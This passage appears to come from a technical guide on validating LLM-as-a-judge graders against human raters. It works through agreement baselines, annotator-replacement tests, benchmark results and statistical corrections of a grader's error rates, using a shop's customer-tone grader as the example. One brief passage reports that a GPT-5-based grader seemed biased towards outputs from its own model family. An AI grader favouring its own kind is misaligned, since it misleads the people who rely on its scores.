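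α(matched) = α over all pairs (median of the other people's ratings of *i*, *h*ᵢⱼ).

Both the person and the grader are now compared with pooled ratings, which removes some of the noise. The comparison still slightly favours the grader, because its target includes one more rating. It also needs at least four raters to work well, since leaving one out of three would leave only two ratings, and their median is hardly steadier than a single rating. The shop has three agents, so it has to rely on the comparison with individuals.

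The baseline makes a large difference. The graders here, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability, did best in the original studies. A message is disputed if its highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

| Ratings | People with each other | One person with the others' median | Grader with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the change was made, all messages | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
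| Why the change was made, disputed messages | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, all code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The grader scores higher than people's agreement with each other in every row. It scores higher than the matched baseline only on the disputed messages, by 0.06, which could be chance.

### A person in the grader's place

Matching the target doesn't remove a second source of bias, which arises when researchers use the same ratings to pick the disputed items and to measure how well people agree on them. Human agreement must be low on these items, because researchers chose them for that disagreement. They didn't use the grader's ratings to choose the items, so the selection doesn't force its score down.

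On summaries whose content adequacy all three people rated differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for the matched human baseline. The grader's lead of 0.43 in both languages was statistically significant.

He et al. then treated one of the human raters as the grader, using only the other two raters' scores to decide which summaries were disputed. This rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. The method of selection can therefore produce the model's entire lead.

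With six raters, a cleaner solution is to have three decide which items are disputed and the other three supply the baseline. With this split, GPT-4 was ahead by just 0.03 on disputed messages for the explanations of why a change was made.

Leaving one person out also gives a fairer comparison on the clear items. When the other five people decided which commit messages were unanimous, the remaining person's agreement with them was 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, rather than the 1.00 guaranteed when all six decide. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so it did worse than a person on the clear items.

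### Newer models in the same comparison

He and colleagues also tested three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on all the items. The table gives each grader's alpha with the median human rating, next to the matched baseline.

| Quality | One person | Original grader | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
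| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
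| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every newer model is below the human baseline in all nine rows. Opus 4.8 improved on the original graders most often, but in only four rows.

The table shows that a shop can't assume a new model agrees with its raters just because the model is better at other things. It doesn't prove that newer models judge worse. The researchers reused prompts from the original studies word for word, and those studies had picked the best of several graders on the same ratings, which favours the original graders. Alpha also penalises a model that ranks summaries well but is consistently a point stricter than people, which a few labelled examples might correct.

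Two methods that combine several ratings from GPT-5.4-mini beat the baseline of 0.40 on readability. CodeVisionary, in which copies of the model discuss a score, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury, which merges the verdicts of several judging strategies, reached 0.46. Only CodeVisionary's lead was statistically significant, and only in one of the researchers' checks. People also agreed so little about readability that it's hard to say what either method was better at. On the other eight qualities, neither method beat the baseline, except CodeVisionary on Python conciseness, by 0.01.

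For teams that need one number, the researchers propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

HCA = Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ)

Here *G*ᵢ is the grader's average distance from people's ratings of item *i*, and *H*ᵢ is people's average distance from each other. *R*ᵢ is the expected distance for a scorer that ignores the item and picks ratings at random, each as often as people give it. The weight *w*ᵢ is *R*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ, or 0 if that is negative. A random scorer gets 0, and a grader as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. The shop's grader gets 0.78. All 50 split replies have a weight of zero, so the score measures only how the grader does on clear replies, where it missed 4 of 20 fails.

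### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these figures shows whether the shop can use the grader in place of an agent. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. The procedure needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The procedure sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the grader matches more of the remaining annotators. Let *ρ*(grader) be the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the person, and *ρ*(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both. The grader beats that annotator if a statistical test supports

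*ρ*(grader) > *ρ*(person) − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. After repeating this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, the researcher accepts the grader if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. When they varied ε for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. A team should therefore fix ε before it sees the result.

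The shop's grader would easily pass the test. Over the 600 comparisons, it does at least as well as the agent 96% of the time, and the agent does at least as well as the grader 94% of the time. But a grader that marks every reply as a pass would do nearly as well, at 90% and 95%, because most replies are clear passes and it ties with the agent on those. If the three agents dissent equally often, this second grader would be accepted at an ε of 0.15, although it never finds a rude reply.

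Calderon and colleagues ran into this problem with SummEval. The experts' majority rating for consistency was 5 on 89% of the summaries, and a small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed the test on that criterion. Across all four criteria, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. To fix this, the researchers give more weight to items with rare labels. With that change, the grader that passes everything would also fail the test in the shop example.

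Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Results often differed between criteria within a dataset. For example, when the models graded photographs of skin lesions, they passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

### AltRA-Test

The original test follows individual annotators across many items, which is impossible if each crowdworker labels only a few or if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Three of them also wrote the original test. Their version works as follows:

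1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw *k* human ratings, usually three, and calculate the panel's agreement, *R*(human). The researchers use Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one rating per item, chosen at random, with the grader's, and calculate the agreement again, *R*(mixed).
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The grader may lower the panel's agreement slightly, by a margin of

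ε = *c* × (*k*₀ / *k*) × (1 − *R*(human)).

The constant *c* is 0.1 by default, so the panel's disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. The researchers chose that value using panels of three, so *k*₀ is 3. The fraction *k*₀/*k* shrinks the margin for larger panels, where replacing one rating has less effect. The grader passes if *R*(mixed) − *R*(human) + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

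For the shop, *R*(human) is 0.51, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.05. Putting the grader in an agent's place raises the panel's agreement to 0.54, but a rough calculation puts the fifth percentile almost exactly at zero, so the grader might narrowly pass or narrowly fail. The grader that passes everything lowers the panel's agreement to 0.19 and clearly fails, because the measure corrects for chance and needs no special weighting to catch it.

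Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt told the model to reason first, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The second count is slightly inflated because each grader had up to five attempts on the same items.

Whether a grader passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars, but none passed when rating the intensity of loneliness in a text, where agreement among people was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes, the grader raised the panel's agreement, and in the rest it kept any loss within the margin.

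In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of graders that were truly more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate graders. On the real data, graders that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. Pass-or-fail labels need more items than labels with several categories, which may be why the shop's result is so close even with 200 replies.

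One of the datasets consists of pictures of known objects, so each item has a correct answer. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has one right answer, but it can't show that the test works for judgements of tone.

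### What a pass leaves open

Both tests use agreement with people as the standard, so they can't detect mistakes that people and the grader share, such as failing to recognise sarcasm. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, the grader that scores best on their test is one that always gives the annotators' majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong.

A grader passes more easily when the human annotators are unreliable. In AltRA-Test, the margin grows as agreement between annotators falls, and in simulations even random labels began to pass once agreement dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test unless agreement is at least 0.2. The shop meets that threshold, but a team that hired careless raters could make almost any grader look like a reasonable replacement for them.

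A grader can also match the panel as a whole but match some of its members poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test against the full pool of 123 annotators. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. These failures were narrow, and each model had 13 chances to fail, so they are a better reason to collect more labels than to reject the models.

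AltRA-Test replaces one rating in three with the grader's. If the grader passes the test, the shop could reasonably use it as the third rater alongside two agents. However, the shop wants to use it alone on thousands of replies, with no other ratings to outweigh its mistakes. Different agents' mistakes partly cancel out, but a grader that misjudges polite demands for proof will misjudge them every time. This grader misses half of the replies that blame the customer. Until that improves, an agent should keep reading a share of the replies the grader passes, particularly those that ask the customer for evidence.

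## How closely graders follow people on different qualities

The shop's grader catches 12 of the 14 falsely cheerful replies but only 9 of the 18 that blame the customer. Other graders are just as uneven. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compares 11 models' judgements with the human ones in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. The models are old now, so the differences between tasks matter more than the scores. The table gives GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human panel for six of the datasets, next to an estimate for a single panel member.

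| What people rated | GPT-4o with the panel | One person with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Everyday dialogue | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| English-to-German translations | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chat about set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chat in an assigned character | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Chat in an assigned character is the closest of these to a brand's tone of voice, and GPT-4o did worst on it. Bavaresco and colleagues argue that how hard the tasks are for people doesn't fully explain such differences. Their argument is less certain for the two chat datasets. Each person's ratings are compared with the panel's average, which probably includes that person's own rating. With three raters, this alone would give a correlation of about 0.58 even if their ratings were unrelated, so people may hardly have agreed about the chats either. Among the qualities people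 rated on a scale, engagingness had low correlations for every model.

### Checking an answer against a reference

Graders do well when they are given the right answer. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, collected 1,994 answers to questions, many about technical or company documents. Three trained professionals compared each answer with a reference and scored it 1, 0.5 (for partial coverage) or 0. Then 54 models did the same. The researchers compared each model with one person at a time, so the models didn't benefit from the averaging that made the shop's grader look better.

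| Rater | Average kappa with one person |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.80 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 |

Five models scored above the human average, by at most 0.012. Han and colleagues call four of them "super-consistent" and ask whether these models are more reliable than people or are missing nuances. A lead that small hardly needs either explanation. The label comes from dividing the lead by a standard deviation based on only three people, which can make a tiny difference look large.

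A small check with a recent grader gave a similar result. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently marked a random sample of just under 100 answers as correct or incorrect. Their kappa with each other was 0.79, and their kappas with the automatic grader were 0.81 and 0.75. For this kind of question, a good grader seems about as useful as a second person.

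### Criteria written by experts

Many tasks have no single right answer, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses such lists for 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, scans and charts. Each task has about 71 pass-or-fail criteria, each stating a value or property the finished work should have. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently checked one piece of finished work, and pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. The grader, GPT-6 Luna with tools to open files and run code, agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts (a kappa of 0.91).

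Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the human ceiling. But the grader disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times as often as another expert did (0.2%). The researchers also tested only the more heavily weighted criteria, to concentrate on facts, figures and structure, so the result may not extend to polish.

Medical criteria require more judgement. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. OpenAI validated its grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 general criteria, such as whether a reply asks for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. OpenAI scored the grader with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.43.

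GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared physicians with each other on the full set and got 0.672. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698. Both models matched an individual physician slightly better than another physician did.

That isn't a demanding standard. About 22% of pairs of physicians' verdicts conflict, compared with about 35% expected by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.38.

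*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested newer graders. Two physicians independently judged whether a response met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements.

| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician with the other | 0.756 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with the settled labels | 0.795 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the settled labels | 0.850 |
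| Qwen3.8-27B with the settled labels | 0.851 |
| Each physician with the settled labels | 0.858 and 0.898 |

All the graders score higher than the first row, but they are compared with the settled labels, which are easier to match than one physician's verdicts. In the last row, both physicians are compared with the same labels and score higher than the graders, but their scores are inflated because their own verdicts helped to produce those labels. A third physician would probably score between the first row and the last, as the graders do.

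Hisada and colleagues also ran graders on the original English version of 52 of these conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. This goes against the result on the full HealthBench set, but the full set is better evidence because this comparison covers only 412 of the 29,511 cases.

OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts scores for response length.

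### Deciding which work is better

Agreement is lower when graders judge only which of two pieces of work is better. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, professionals from the relevant occupation compared a model's output with a human expert's. A verdict counts as 1 if the model wins, 0 if the expert wins and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between verdicts *H* and *A* is 1 − |*H* − *A*|. Average agreement was 70.8% between two professionals and 65.7% between a professional and a grader based on GPT-5. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't grade reliably.

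A grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so neither figure is high. On the same measure, Singh and colleagues' experts agreed 99.8% of the time about whether the work met stated requirements. Much of the gap probably comes from asking for an overall preference instead, though the tasks also differ. Such preferences can also change when someone else does the judging. When OpenAI asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

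The grader was less reliable on outputs from strong OpenAI models. This is partly because the comparisons were closer, as people also agreed less about strong models. But the grader came closest to the human level on other companies' models, which suggests it was also biased towards models from its own family.

On general helpfulness, Norman and colleagues' 21 graders had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 with people on MT-Bench. Some studies report much higher figures because they ask people to approve the grader's scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts found 96% of a grader's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. But the grader's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with people's own scores, which the study describes as close to the agreement between people. Approval is a much easier test than independent agreement, since a person may accept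 a 6 from the grader after giving the same answer a 7.

### Empathy

Empathy is closer to what the shop wants to measure. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Experts, crowdworkers and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 21 questions from four sets of guidelines. The table gives weighted kappas for five questions and the median for all 21.

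| Question | One expert with another | Gemini with the experts' median | Crowd with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did it give practical support? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did it validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Did it show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
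| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The paper's conclusion that models approach the reliability of experts is broadly fair, but Gemini was again compared with the median of three experts, which is an easier target than a single expert. With a single-rater reliability of 0.58, the earlier formulas give a panel of three a reliability of 0.81, so a fourth expert would score about √(0.58 × 0.81) = 0.68 against the panel. Gemini was therefore probably somewhat worse than an expert, though clearly better than the crowd.

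The median also obscures how little Gemini agreed with experts about whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, even though the experts agreed moderately with one another. The question covers only 50 conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain. This result still matters most to the shop, because an implied accusation is a similar fault that can also appear in a polite sentence.

Experts may also be the wrong standard if the goal is for people to feel supported. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had received the support, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers suspect that both the crowd and the recipients rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar. A shop could test this by asking some customers how a reply came across, separately from whether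 they got their refund.

### Literary quality

Readers of fiction disagree so much that a grader can't match all of them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared human writing with a model's imitations of literary authors. When the model had only examples in its prompt, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers 44.0%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on books, both groups preferred the model's writing, experts 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. Lay readers mostly cited qualities such as clarity and flow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for writing long sentences.

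*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide in earlier research, where lay readers often favoured machine-written text and literary experts favoured professional writers. It attributes the conflict partly to differences between two types of reader. One type is mostly lay people who value readability and varied vocabulary.

A grader can follow different groups on different qualities. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a grader's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and crowdworkers, but its scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted only the crowdworkers' preferences. On SummEval's summaries, Haldar and colleagues' two graders followed the experts more closely than the crowd on every quality except fluency.

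Graders also seem to be too generous to machine-written fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and a model rated human-written and machine-written stories without knowing who wrote them. The model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity. On several aspects, including originality, the model gave every machine-written story a perfect score. Such scores can't help a developer choose between two machine-written stories, even if the model is right to prefer them to human-written ones.

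### Why agreement is weaker on taste

Graders may match human judgement less closely on matters of taste because people disagree more with each other, because written criteria leave more out, or because models have biases of their own. Any of these would lower kappa, so a low kappa alone doesn't show which is the cause.

Human disagreement probably accounts for some of the mismatch between graders and people. Across the 21 empathy questions, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts when the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). But a badly defined question could lower both kinds of agreement, because it is hard for both the experts and the grader to interpret.

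Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed in their HealthBench verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts and the physician for 2.4%, while the other 82% was specific to individual cases. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with evaluative wording, but a model that combined such wording with the lengths of the criterion and the response explained only about 1% of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so neither better wording nor more context would remove most of the disagreement.

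Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, come closest to separating these explanations. They used 42 tasks in which people had already made a choice, such as giving a story an upvote or a paper a prize. For each task, they trained one model on scores for written criteria and another that could also read the text itself. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't, where 0.5 is a guess. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

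(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with text − 0.5).

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model reached 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria captured 57% (0.165 / 0.292) of the model's improvement over chance. Random disagreement between voters can't explain the rest, because a model can't learn to predict noise in new stories.

The list of criteria was also long enough. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that more criteria would raise it only to 0.668. Better prompts would add at most 0.05 and a perfect grader at most 0.031. People who examined texts that the criteria undervalued often pointed to clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but had trouble describing them precisely enough for a grader to recognise them.

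The main doubt is whether the model that reads the text has learned taste or something incidental, such as which genres get more votes. As the researchers controlled for more of these incidental features, the model's AUC fell towards 0.73, leaving a smaller gap.

There was no gap for stories that editors had picked for best-of lists. Across the 42 tasks, written criteria captured expert selections best and community votes worst. This is encouraging for the shop, whose manager decides what good tone means, although one manager's taste could be harder to write down than an editor's.

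Models' own preferences are harder to isolate. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability, found that model graders' scores correlated with each other at above 0.5, and suggests that this reflects shared biases. But accurate graders would also agree with each other, and the human experts' scores correlated more closely, at 0.67. The blind story ratings are better evidence that the model is biased, at least relative to those readers, because both rated the same stories.

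Such a bias could arise if training teaches models to write predictable prose and then to prefer it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by having models from different stages of training choose the more creative of two stories from another model family. Training after the initial stage made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their judgements of stories. If graders do prefer predictable writing, they probably don't learn that preference during this later training.

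### Have frontier models closed the gap?

On some tasks, model-based graders have matched or outperformed people. The best graders in *Judge's Verdict* agree with a person about as well as another person does, and so do the graders on the full HealthBench set. A 2025 model was already well ahead of crowdworkers at judging empathy. A team that would otherwise use one hurried annotator for such tasks might lose little by using a strong grader.

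The evidence doesn't show that every frontier model can replace a person on every quality. Newer graders passed AltRA-Test in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and the three recent models that He and colleagues tested on software fell short of a person on all nine qualities. In the Japanese health test, GPT-6.1-Sol did worst of nine combinations of model and setting, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did best. Qwen did better with reasoning off (0.851) than on (0.820 to 0.825).

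Strong models can also be far too strict. All nine combinations in the health test gave lower scores than the settled labels implied. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) found a much larger gap between models' and teaching assistants' scores for students' projects, using 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants' mark | Correlation with it |
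|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did, but its marks were about 41 points lower than theirs. Haiku 4.5 had the closest average mark but the least similar ranking. The models may have marked more strictly partly because they had no report showing whether the students' code ran and used a slightly different rubric. The teaching assistants may also have been lenient.

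Two graders that agree with people equally well can still produce different results. *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with another grader on HealthBench, and one model's score fell by 6.4 points on the 34 general criteria but rose on the full test. So if the shop upgrades its grader, its reported failure rate could jump even though the assistant's replies haven't changed.

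## Correcting the scores of a grader that makes mistakes

The shop has rewritten its assistant's prompt and wants to know how much the tone has improved. It takes 5,000 customer messages from its busiest month, generates one reply to each with the old prompt and one with the new, and runs the frozen grader on all 10,000 replies. The grader fails 25% of the old prompt's replies and 8% of the new prompt's. The agents would fail different percentages, and the improvement is probably larger than the grader's 17 points.

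### From the observed rate to the true rate

By the equation behind balanced accuracy, if people would fail a share *x* of the replies, the grader will on average fail

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

The shop's grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so its misses and false alarms cancel out only when the true failure rate is about 14%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find this rate, which is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). If the assistant is rude less often than that, false alarms outnumber misses and the raw rate is too high. If it is rude more often, the raw rate is too low.

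To recover *x*, collect the terms that contain it:

*y* = (1 − specificity) + *x* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Subtracting (1 − specificity) and dividing gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The old prompt's corrected rate is (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.65, or about 31%, and the new prompt's is 0.03 / 0.65, or about 5%. The improvement is about 26 percentage points.

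The counts for the old prompt show why this works. If 1,538 of the 5,000 replies are rude, the grader catches 70% of them, or 1,077. It also wrongly fails 5% of the other 3,462, or 173. Together these make 1,250 failed replies, which is 25% of the 5,000, the rate that the shop observed.

The formula can produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. If the grader had failed only 3% of the new replies, the corrected rate would be −3%, because a specificity of 0.95 means the grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies. Lee and colleagues set negative rates to zero, but a clearly negative result suggests that the grader's specificity is different on the new replies.

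### How uncertain the corrected rate is

If the shop ignored the grader's mistakes, it would report the old prompt's rate as 25%, give or take 1.2 points. The margin is small because 5,000 is a large sample, but the whole interval is well below 31%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was one of a few values. Intervals that allowed for the grader's errors contained it about 95% of the time.

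The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds to its variance:

variance = [*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*(pass) + *x*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*(fail)] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of graded replies, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, *m*(pass) and *m*(fail) are the numbers of labelled replies that people passed and failed, and *J* is Youden's *J*, which is 0.65.

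| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From the 5,000 graded replies | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| From specificity (160 labelled passes) | 0.00014 | 0.00027 |
| From sensitivity (40 labelled fails) | 0.00050 | 0.00001 |
| Variance, after dividing by *J*² | 0.00160 | 0.00070 |
| 95% margin | ±7.8 points | ±5.2 points |

Almost three-quarters of the old prompt's variance comes from having only 40 labelled failing replies. Grading a million more replies would reduce the margin only from 7.8 points to 7.6. For the new prompt, nearly all the uncertainty is about specificity, because most of the replies the grader fails may be false alarms.

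The simple formula is unreliable with so few labels, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate, make a similar adjustment to the batch, and shift the interval slightly. The resulting intervals are 24% to 40% for the old prompt and 0% to 9% for the new one.

The shop mainly cares about the difference between the two corrected rates. Both use the same sensitivity and specificity, so the specificity term cancels and the difference is 17 / 0.65, or about 26 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives a variance formula for this case, which gives a margin of about 6 points either way. That margin is right only if the grader is equally accurate on both prompts' replies.

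None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the labels contain mistakes, sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the annotators instead of correctness, and that this distorts the corrected scores too. Suppose that 4 of the 12 replies that the agents labelled rude and the grader missed were really acceptable. Sensitivity would rise to 78%, and the old prompt's corrected rate would fall from 31% to 28%.

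### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the grader's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It adds the average gap between people and the grader on the labelled replies:

estimate = grader's rate on the batch + (people's rate on the labelled replies − grader's rate on them)

For the old prompt this is 25% + (20% − 18%), or 27%. The method also works for numerical ratings.

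The answer differs from 31% because the labelled replies and the new batch have different failure rates. With this grader, the true failure rate *x* minus the observed rate is 0.35*x* − 0.05. That gap is 2 points for the labelled replies, where the true rate is 20%, and nearly 6 points for the new batch, where it is 31%. PPI corrects the new batch by only 2 points because it uses the gap from the labelled replies.

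The shop can check whether its 200 labelled replies resemble the batch by comparing the grader's failure rates on the two. The grader failed 18% of the labelled replies and 25% of the batch, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the labelled replies were a random sample of the batch. So 31% is the better estimate, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, PPI likewise became biased once the two failure rates differed, while Rogan-Gladen did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan-Gladen with another method, which converts a grader's score into an expected human label. The other method's bias reached 14 points when the labelled set was unrepresentative, while Rogan-Gladen's stayed below 1 point on average. When the labelled set matched the test data, however, the other method was more precise.

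PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

estimate = people's rate on the labelled replies + λ × (grader's rate on the batch − grader's rate on the labelled replies)

For the old prompt this is 20% plus λ times 7 points.

| Weight λ | Estimate | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | The human labels alone |
| 0.68 | 25% | PPI++ with the weight that minimises variance |
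| 1 | 27% | The original PPI |
| 1.54, which is 1/*J* | 31% | Rogan-Gladen |

Fiedler proves the last row. If a developer wants to use labels from one set of outputs to correct another set with a different failure rate, the weight has to be 1/*J*, and PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen. The weight of 0.68 comes from

λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *x*(1 − *x*)*J* / [*y*(1 − *y*)],

with *x* and *y* taken from the *m* labelled replies. It shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse, so a useless grader does little harm. (The 25% in the table matches the raw rate only by coincidence.)

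If the labelled replies were a random sample of the batch, the grader would fail about the same share of both, and the 7-point difference would be close to zero. All four weights would then give similar estimates, and the choice of weight would affect only their precision.

### Are the human labels better on their own?

Suppose the agents label 200 replies chosen at random from the old prompt's 5,000, and people would fail 31% of the 5,000 if they graded all of them. The variance formulas then give the following margins of error.

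| Labels | Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 existing ones | Rogan-Gladen | ±7.8 points |
| 200 new ones from the batch | Rogan-Gladen | ±6.9 points |
| 200 new ones from the batch | Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| 200 new ones from the batch | PPI | ±5.0 points |
| 200 new ones from the batch | PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

With new labels, Rogan-Gladen does worse than simply reporting the share that the agents failed. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. Given an unlimited supply of graded outputs and a large number of labels, the correction is more precise than the same number of human labels only if

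*x*(1 − *x*) ≥ [(1 − *x*) × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) + *x* × *Se*(1 − *Se*)] / *J*².

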